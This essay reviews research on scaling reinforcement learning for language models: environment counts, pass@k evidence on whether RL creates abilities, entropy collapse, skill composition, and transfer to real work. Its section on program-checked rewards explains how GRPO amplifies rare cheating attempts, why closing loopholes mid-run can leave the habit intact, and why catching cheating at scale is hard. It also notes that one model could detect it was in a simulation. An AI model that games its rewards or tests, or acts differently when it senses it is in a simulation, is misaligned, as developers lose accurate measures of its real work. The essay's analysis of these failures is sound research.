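The controls are unusually careful. Every run used the same 10,240 tasks, about 2 million rollouts and 1,000 updates, regardless of the number of environments, and compute varied by only a few percent. Changing only the random seeds or starting states, not the rules, gave an α of just 0.07. Environments ranked first, tasks second and rollouts last in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of work.

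However, the environments in this main experiment are all versions of one Python tool. One version keeps variables between calls, and another discards them. Some versions block a common numerical library or cut off the output after 200 characters. Training with these quirks may well make a model more adaptable, but 256 versions of a Python tool differ far less than 256 kinds of work would.

The formula also predicts much larger gains than these experiments found. In a preliminary experiment with the same model and type of task, going from 64 to 256 environments raised the success rate from 28.1% to 31.2%. With the α of 0.41 and L∞ of 0.10 that He and colleagues report, it should have risen to about 47%. In a separate comparison, sets of 16 and 256 environments gave 27.8% and 34.5%, but the formula would predict about 62% for the larger set. The preliminary experiment doesn't show a clear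 advantage for environments either. Quadrupling the number of environments added 3.1 points, compared with 3.0 for tasks and 5.2 for rollouts, though each comparison began at a different point on its curve. Unless the researchers can explain the mismatch, these exponents are not a reliable basis for planning a training run.

Their best evidence does not depend on the fitted curve. He and colleagues kept the total at 64 environments and the compute constant, and changed how many separate repositories or apps those environments came from. One run used a single repository in 64 variants, while another used eight repositories in eight variants each. They then tested the models on software repairs in repositories that were not in the training set, and on tasks that needed at least one unfamiliar app:

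| Repositories or apps × variants of each | Software repair | App tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% |

Both columns rise at every step, although the number of environments, as He and colleagues count them, never changes. Training on different software therefore helps more than training on variants of the same software. The last doubling, to eight repositories or apps, added only 0.9 points in each column. Returns may fall quickly, or cutting the variants of each repository or app from 16 to 8 may have cancelled part of the benefit. Eight is also tiny compared with the thousands that companies report. A third version of the experiment used websites, but its test tasks came from the same sites as the training tasks, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar sites.

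He and colleagues also found that the effects of adding environments and adding tasks depend on each other. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no gain. Szot and colleagues found that spreading a small number of tasks over many apps made their models worse. A useful law would therefore have to include both the number of environments and the number of tasks.

To reach thousands of environments, a developer will probably have to let models write many of them. He and colleagues tested this by replacing real environments with synthetic ones while keeping the total constant. Success fell 5% below the level reached with only real environments when there were about nine synthetic environments for each real one. The same drop occurred at about three to one for tasks and 1.4 to one for rollouts. They think synthetic environments work better than synthetic tasks or rollouts because environments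 are programs that have to run, so many errors show up immediately. But a program can run perfectly and still imitate real software poorly, and whether skills from simulations carry over to real work is a separate question.

### What would establish an environment scaling law?

The evidence indicates that when a developer has enough tasks, spreading them over more varied environments usually makes a model better at unfamiliar environments of a similar kind. No experiment described here establishes a scaling law for the number of environments in RL. It is also unknown how large the gains are, or how long they continue, at the scale of frontier training.

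A convincing experiment could start with 3,000 environments that differ in their underlying software, with variants of the same program counted once. The researchers would train copies of one model on 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 of them, using 30,000 tasks and the same number of rollouts and amount of compute each time. The smallest set would have 3,000 tasks per environment and the largest would have 10. The tasks in each set would also need similar pass rates at the start, because otherwise one set could produce better results just by having more tasks of a useful difficulty.

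Runs with fewer environments would each need several repeats with different random selections, because a single unlucky set of ten could distort the whole curve. The losses after BabyAI training show how much one environment can matter. A different team should build the test environments, with interfaces that do not appear in training, so that the model cannot benefit from having learned one team's design habits.

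The researchers would then fit a curve to the runs with up to 300 environments and publish a forecast for 1,000 and 3,000 environments before training those models. They would have to repeat the experiment with, say, 300,000 tasks, because the best number of environments in the study by Szot and colleagues changed with the number of tasks. With three selections at each size, the total would be 36 runs. This would be expensive for a university, but a frontier laboratory could do it with a small model and environments it already owns.

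## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

Longer RL runs with more tasks and environments will keep improving a model only if they can teach it to do things it could not do before. RL might instead just make the model more reliable at finding solutions that the base model already finds occasionally. The gains would then end once the model finds those solutions nearly every time, and only better pretraining could raise the limit. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert writes that the optimistic case for scaling RL depends entirely on RL being able to learn ever harder tasks.

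### What a single attempt hides

Researchers usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the 2% to 60%, the chance of success rises by 58 points for a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises by only 0.6 points. Users will notice a large improvement, since few people can check 256 answers, but the base model could already solve the problem.

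RL can even reduce the share of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts at each. Suppose a model has a 2% pass rate on each of 100 problems, and RL raises the rate to 60% on 97 of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the expected share solved rises from 2% to 58%. With 256 attempts, the share solved at least once falls from 99.4% to 97%. The model does better without RL from about 174 attempts onward.

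Tests can miss very rare successes. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in a test of 256 attempts, so a score of zero does not prove that the ability is absent. But with unlimited attempts, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce every proof. Asking whether reinforcement learning created an ability therefore only makes sense for a practical number of attempts.

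### The case that RL only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RL only "sharpens" a model, meaning it concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model before and after RL on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME. They also tested coding models and a model that reads images.

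The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then took the lead. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

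Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last column falls at every stage, which supports their view that training narrows what the model can solve. But the first two columns suggest that the narrow training data was part of the cause. After step 150, the model gained 16.4 points on the problems it trained on and only 3.2 on new ones. At 128 problems per step, it had gone through the collection about 29 times by the end, slightly more than the 25 passes that Tan and colleagues found harmless.

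The table also shows that these runs left much room for improvement, even if RL can only sharpen abilities the base model already has. After 450 steps, the model solved 28% of new problems on the first attempt, while the base model could solve 69% given 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms and found a gap of more than 40 points between these two measures with each one.

Guessing does not explain the result away, though a common objection is that a base model given 256 attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound base-model solution for 24 of 25 such school word problems and five of six such AIME problems. Their reading may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73,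 only because two arithmetic errors cancel out (it uses 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905). Its method is sound, however, and the same pattern appeared in coding models, where lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

A stronger objection is that the runs were short. Yue and colleagues stopped theirs after 450 steps, and they leave open whether more training would let a model surpass its base model. When they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the model did somewhat better when tested with 128 attempts per problem. They suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction could help overcome the limit.

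They also found that distillation behaves differently. A model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. But R1 had itself gone through large-scale RL, so some of what the smaller model learned by imitation may have originally come from RL.

### How solid are the crossings?

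Two curves can cross by chance, especially when the difference at high *k* depends on a handful of problems. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, counts a crossing only if there is clear statistical evidence that the RL-trained model leads at low *k* and trails at high *k*. Of nine published RL-trained models tested at the usual limits on answer length, one narrowly met that standard, but it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. The crossings may still be real, because Yang also calculates that a test with 1,000 problems will often miss a small one.

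A short limit on answer length also made RL look better than it was in one comparison. At 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% after RL, and each of those attempts counted as a failure. With the same models and problems, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang then tested four models at 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems that overlapped with none of the other problem sets. The last column follows from the other figures:

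| RL-trained model | Change at 1 attempt | Change at 128 attempts | Problems lost | Problems newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |

The curves from before and after RL crossed somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts for the two small models, but did not cross for the two larger ones. After RL, each model solved some problems it had failed before and failed some it had solved. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 128.

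Many of the losses are real, though. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. In a separate test at 16,000 tokens, 13 of the 22 problems that ProRL had lost stayed unsolved through 4,352 attempts each. On lost problems, the models usually finished their reasoning normally and gave a wrong answer, often the same one each time. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to a few of these problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

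So the crossings came from about 3% of problems on which training had locked in a mistake. Without those problems, both small models stayed ahead at every number of attempts. This is a much milder problem than a general loss of ability on hard problems, and better training might prevent it.

In another experiment, Yang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version with up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four RL versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts, and by the end they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it had. A version trained on written solutions had solved 24 more. The RL runs lasted only 100 updates, so they are weak evidence about long runs.

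### Entropy collapse

RL tends to make a model's attempts more alike. In Yang's controlled runs, the starting model gave an average of 18 different answers to a problem over 256 attempts, and the RL-trained versions gave about four. Researchers measure such variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If four continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% probability and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A sharp fall in entropy early in training is called entropy collapse.

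This happens because RL reinforces valid methods in proportion to how often the model uses them. Suppose a model solves a problem by one valid method in 20% of attempts and by another in 2%. The first appears ten times as often in the rollouts, so the updates reinforce it ten times as often, and its lead grows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds in a theoretical analysis that, without a penalty for drifting from the original model, all the probability ends up on the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

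Low entropy eventually stalls a run because nearly identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. The model also stops producing the unusual approaches that might solve a harder problem.

The American chip company NVIDIA tested several remedies while extending RL on a small model, in a project called ProRL, short for prolonged RL. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe what they did:

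- They sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.6. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token. On its own, this only delayed the collapse.
- They loosened DAPO's upper limit on reinforcing unlikely tokens from 28% to 40%.
- They kept a small penalty for drift, as DeepSeek had. Because it gradually came to dominate the updates, they renewed the reference copy whenever progress stalled, and reset the optimiser, the part of the software that sets the size of each update.

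These measures kept the run going, but more variety does not always help. One setting that raised entropy further did not improve learning. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. They also found that a penalty for drift made results at 128 attempts much worse. NVIDIA started from a model that had already learned to reason, while Yue and colleagues started from a plain base model, which may explain why the penalty helped NVIDIA's run but hurt theirs.

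### Does training for longer widen the reach?

NVIDIA's run took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight stages, using about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model scored about 15 points higher than the starting model in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain was only better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong format even on easy puzzles. The trained model often made no real progress on some harder kinds of puzzle. *Scaling Up RL* reports no results for large numbers of attempts per problem, so these gains could reflect new abilities or more reliable use of existing ones.

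In a follow-up, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, report that ProRL levels off after about 3,000 steps. They continued from that point in two ways:

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours on 64 H100s | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
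| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

A solution that the model finds in 1% of attempts appears at least once in 15% of groups of 16 attempts, but in 99.4% of groups of 512. With small groups, the updates mostly reinforce other solutions, and the probability of the rare one can fall even though it is correct. Larger groups reduce this risk, and they also doubled the speed of generation.

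Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration and is not a fundamental limit of RL. Their table supports the claim about exploration better than the claim about limits. The extra training took about 11,000 GPU-hours and added 1.3 points in mathematics, so the model had started to improve again, but slowly. The table also doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't.

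Yang's result for ProRL bears more directly on that question and is negative for competition mathematics. But the starting model had already learned mathematics from R1's outputs, which left RL less to add. On coding problems, the result depended on the limit on answer length. Yang found no reliable sign that ProRL fell behind with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but with a limit of 2,000, which most of its attempts reached before finishing, it was clearly behind at every number of attempts up to 64. The evidence suggests that prolonged training on varied tasks may widen the range of problems a model can solve where the starting model is weak, and mostly makes it more reliable where the starting model is already strong.

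### Building new skills from old ones

RL can only reinforce solutions that appear in rollouts, but it can teach a model to solve a task it almost never solved before by first training it on the parts. Suppose a task takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts, so a test of 256 attempts would include a success only 0.3% of the time. If RL on shorter tasks raises each step to 90%, the model completes the whole task 59% of the time. RL has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but in any practical test the model would appear to have gained a new ability.

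Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. They had a model predict the output of made-up functions that transform strings of letters, so that the tasks could not have appeared in pretraining. The blog version adds that the model learned to combine functions if the RL tasks required it.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* removes doubt about what the model had seen before by pretraining a small model from scratch on a known set of symbol-rewriting rules. RL then rewarded only correct final answers. Afterwards, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training on the model's own successful attempts, without the rest of RL, helped early on, but the gains then levelled off.

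Larger models show similar gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Models trained on such pairs also did better on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary RL | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Models trained with ordinary RL could already solve many of the chains, so the new training made an existing ability much more reliable rather than creating it. The result does show that practice at combining two steps carries over to combining three.

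Skills learned through RL transfer to new problems only to a limited extent. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. RL helped the model solve problems with more numbers than in training and problems that needed arrangements of the calculation it had not practised, but some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) found weaker transfer. Models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

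*OMEGA* and the string experiment are compatible, because *OMEGA* left combined problems out of the training. A model seems to need practice at combining skills, since practicing each one alone is often not enough. This makes the choice of training tasks more important.

### What the starting model has to supply

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before RL began. They invented an arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers and two kinds of problem. In one, the model carries out a list of operations. In the other, it is given the result and has to find the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind, and undoing the operations one by one suits the second.

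Researchers taught one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work forwards, another to work backwards and a third to do either at random. All three then solved about 80% of short problems. After RL on longer problems, the first levelled off at about 60% and the second at about 50%, while the third reached at least 95%. The first two never discovered the method they hadn't been taught, whereas the third had learned which method to use for which problem.

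The experiment used small models on an artificial task, in runs of 500 to 1,000 steps, and a larger model might have found the missing method. But it shows that two models with the same score can improve by very different amounts in RL, so a developer who chooses a base model by its single-attempt score could pick the wrong one.

RL can also reach new solutions when it trains agents, because a search result or an error message can supply information the model lacks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, with 64 attempts at each. The starting model solved 77 questions at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the starting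 model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved.

If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least that favourably 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the RL-trained model can solve a wider range of questions. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. A model trained on worked examples for the same 200 training questions solved only 73. The RL-trained model solved nine that this model missed, and missed one that it solved.

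*KARL* (2026) describes search agents based on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger open model. After three rounds of RL, the agent's expected best score from two attempts was higher than the starting model's from 16. The agent also solved some training problems that the starting model had failed 16 times. The paper presents this as direct evidence of new abilities, but 16 attempts are too few to establish that. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 72% of cases, and the crossings reported for mathematics mostly came after more than 16 attempts.

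### What the mathematical results of 2026 can show

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The solutions did not exist in any text the models had learned from, so these systems can do more than repeat what people have already written. The results do not show that RL was responsible, because the systems also used a great deal of inference compute and base models that had improved quickly that year, at least by OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss.

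A rough calculation shows why the effects of RL, pretraining and repeated sampling are hard to separate. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. An attempt then succeeds 0.6% of the time. If training raises the accuracy per step to 99%, an attempt succeeds 37% of the time. Either RL or better pretraining could produce that improvement. But even without further training, if the weaker model makes 256 attempts and a program checks them, there is a 78% chance that at least one is correct.

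The results do make the sceptical argument matter less in practice. Even if RL can only bring out abilities the base model already has, those now include solving some problems that no mathematician had solved.

### Which positions survive?

Yue and colleagues' finding holds for short runs on narrow data, where RL mainly makes a model more reliable and can leave it unable to solve a few problems it used to solve. It doesn't hold in general, because the two larger models in Yang's clean test could still solve as wide a range of problems after RL, and the symbol-rewriting experiment produced solutions that the pretrained model almost never found. The sceptical view is still partly right, since the starting model has to produce useful pieces often enough for rollouts to contain them, and no experiment here shows RL producing a whole strategy that the model lacked.

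RL can combine skills the base model already has into abilities it would practically never show, provided that the developer supplies tasks that require such combinations and get harder in small enough steps. There is little evidence that longer training alone is enough. ProRL had nearly stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and a change in how the model explored restarted its progress.

On either view, the base model affects how far a run can go. A stronger base model starts with more strategies and gets more individual steps right, which is consistent with the higher plateau that Khatri and colleagues found for their larger model. But base models score more than 40 points higher with 256 attempts than their RL-trained versions do with one, so a long run can still gain a great deal before that limit matters.

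## Do gains in training carry over to real work?

Even if long runs teach a model new abilities, a rising RL curve shows only that the model satisfies its verifiers more often. Verifiers approximate what customers want, sometimes badly. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and a lot of professional work has no scoring program. Skills learned in a simulated office may also fail in a real one, where colleagues give incomplete instructions and files are disorganized.

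### When a higher score means worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), published before RL on reasoning tasks became common, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of flawed scoring. They studied reward models, language models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. These predictions serve as the reward in RL. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then applied RL to a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, using a small reward model to provide the reward and the large one to judge the results.

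The small reward model's score kept rising, but the large one's rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The fall followed a simple formula:

true reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it disappears. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero, where the model is no better than before RL, at 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, it looks like this:

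| Distance *d* | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 0 |
| 16 | −1.74 |

When Gao and colleagues used no penalty for drift, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By the formula, a run 2.7 times the ideal length loses everything it gained, even though the score the developer sees is at its highest.

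Part of the problem is noise. The reward model overrates some answers, and RL reinforces those along with the good ones. If true quality and the reward model's errors vary by the same amount, only half of any rise in the score is real. Independent noise like this slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the model moving towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the original comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

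Larger reward models had a lower β. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak true reward from 1.79 to 3.09, and the peak occurs at a distance of 10.3 instead of 4.5. A penalty for drift had much the same effect as stopping early. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run should help more. The formula implies that splitting the run into *k* equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, would multiply the maximum true reward by *k*. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, and they expected it to fail when *k* is large.

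These results are old and come from small models that were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well.

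*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how much human feedback a given amount of optimisation needs, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The study selected or reweighted a model's answers instead of training the model by RL. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing without more comparisons. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 25%, so the human feedback needed for further gains quickly becomes expensive.

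### Loopholes in program-checked rewards

A test suite applies the same rule however much training has changed the model, so it doesn't gradually lose accuracy as a reward model does. The formula from 2022 therefore can't predict when a run on mathematics or code will go wrong. But tests cover only part of what a programmer wants. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests, though some make better design trade-offs. All of these solutions earn the same reward, so RL doesn't train the model to choose the better design.

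Reward hacking is the more serious failure. Counting the loopholes in environments doesn't show how often models use them. The leaks in Xiaomi's environments, for instance, help only a model that reads the log of past code changes.

GRPO can quickly reinforce cheating on a task the model otherwise fails to solve. If one attempt in 64 earns the reward by cheating and the other 63 fail, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. On an easier task, training can favor honest solutions over the same cheating because they appear more often among the attempts.

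Screening tasks by difficulty doesn't remove the problem. If cheating works 2% of the time, a task with no honest solution can pass the usual screen, which requires one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and look like a hard task that the model is just starting to learn.

Longer training could make reward hacking either more or less common. As the model improves, it solves more of its old tasks without tricks, but the developer keeps adding harder ones on which a trick may be the only way to succeed. A longer run also gives the model more chances to find rare loopholes. A trick that comes up once in a million rollouts would appear about five times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts and about 100 times in the 100 million that Reflection AI reported for Beam.

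Barber and Denain write that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, while companies greatly expanded RL. More RL evidently doesn't have to mean more cheating, but they give no rates, and some of the apparent improvement could be cheating that developers missed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that discussion of how often a trait appears as training goes on still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. It proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of guessing at the cause.

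Closing a loophole mid-run may not get rid of the habit. If the model keeps trying the old trick on a task it can't otherwise solve, every attempt now scores zero, so the update does nothing to discourage the trick. A penalty for cheating restores the training signal. If one attempt in eight scores −1 and the rest score 0, the penalized attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. But the penalty also rewards any cheating that escapes detection. The developer could instead go back to a checkpoint from before the trick spread, but would lose the training done since then.

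Catching cheating takes a lot of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR checks its evaluations of finished models. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, and then several people review each one. METR can do this for the roughly 1,000 attempts in an evaluation. In a training run with 100 million rollouts, flagging even 0.1% would leave 100,000 for people to read, so a developer has to leave most of the checking to programs and other models, which also have loopholes.

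### Rewards for work that no program can score

Developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for tasks such as a legal memo or a business plan. A second language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. This reintroduces a learned judge and the risk of over-optimisation that comes with it.

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) is the company's own account of training a model this way for finance, law, consulting and operations. In one task about a company's financial forecast, a good answer explains that the board can approve the forecast now, but lawyers still have to clear the wording for outsiders. Paper Instruments' criterion requires the answer to separate what the board can approve now from what still needs clearance. Requiring the phrase "sole forecast basis" would reject correct answers that use other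 words, while requiring only a useful update would accept answers that leave out the legal clearance. Each criterion tests one idea and is marked yes or no, so the model can earn credit for one part of the work while missing another.

Paper Instruments used only artificially generated tasks, not records of real requests, because users leave so much unsaid. Someone who asks for the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a rubric based on that request would penalise a reasonable ranking by market value. Artificial tasks avoid this problem, but they give the model no practice at working out what a vague request means, which is a large part of office work.

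After training, Ultramarine scored an average of 4.1 points higher than its base model, GLM-5.3 Flash, across six benchmarks of professional work. On the company's internal test, it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and finished no more than three points behind GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each task cost $0.13 with Ultramarine, compared with $1.26 for GPT-6 Sol, $2.09 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $6.96 for Opus 5.5 and $8.19 for Fable 5.

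The 4.1 points are more informative than the comparison with rivals, which depends on a test that outsiders can't inspect. Paper Instruments also ran the four rival models at their maximum reasoning setting, which makes them look expensive. If the internal test uses the same style of rubric as the training, part of Ultramarine's score may come from learning that style. Encouragingly, Ultramarine generated 6.5% fewer tokens than its base model, so it doesn't seem to have learned to satisfy more criteria by padding its answers.

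If a rubric isn't reliable enough, a developer can train the model to imitate good examples instead. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered this more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but hard to grade. Imitation needs only one good attempt per task.

### The gap between simulation and practice

Robotics researchers call the difference between simulated and real performance the sim-to-real gap. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, gives the example of Figure, a start-up that trained a robot in simulation and found that the real robot could walk without any adjustment. The approach works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks similar gaps help explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics but has changed the work of lawyers, architects and salespeople much less.

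In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still face a persistent sim-to-real gap everywhere else. He considers this unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation in practice.

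John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and one of the three researchers behind the 2022 study of reward models, agreed with Millidge's answer and added another obstacle. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its weaker areas limit what it can do, especially poor judgment and an inability to check its own work adequately. Schulman noted that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. If coding takes 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the whole job gets only about 2.5 times faster.

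More varied environments might narrow the gap that Millidge describes, since in small experiments, practice in several apps helped models use unfamiliar ones. They would probably improve judgment less, because the developer must first find a way to score it. Realistic simulations also have limits, since Cursor's model could sometimes detect that it was in one.

### METR's results on longer tasks

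METR defines a model's time horizon as how long people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually did at least as well as the skilled people METR tested.

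The trend has held up well under outside scrutiny, but the exact horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

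A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it doesn't explain the growth in 2026, when the leading models were already well past 30 minutes.

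A model's chance of success also varies between tasks about as long as its horizon, instead of being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's results are evidence of transfer, because working independently for long stretches on new tasks takes more than repeating a practised solution. However, the tasks METR uses to compute horizons resemble those that companies use for RL. They are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than real jobs, and found in earlier work that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when tests were used.

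### Work that is hard to score

For the November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so progress isn't limited to what programs can check, but the models are starting from a much lower level.

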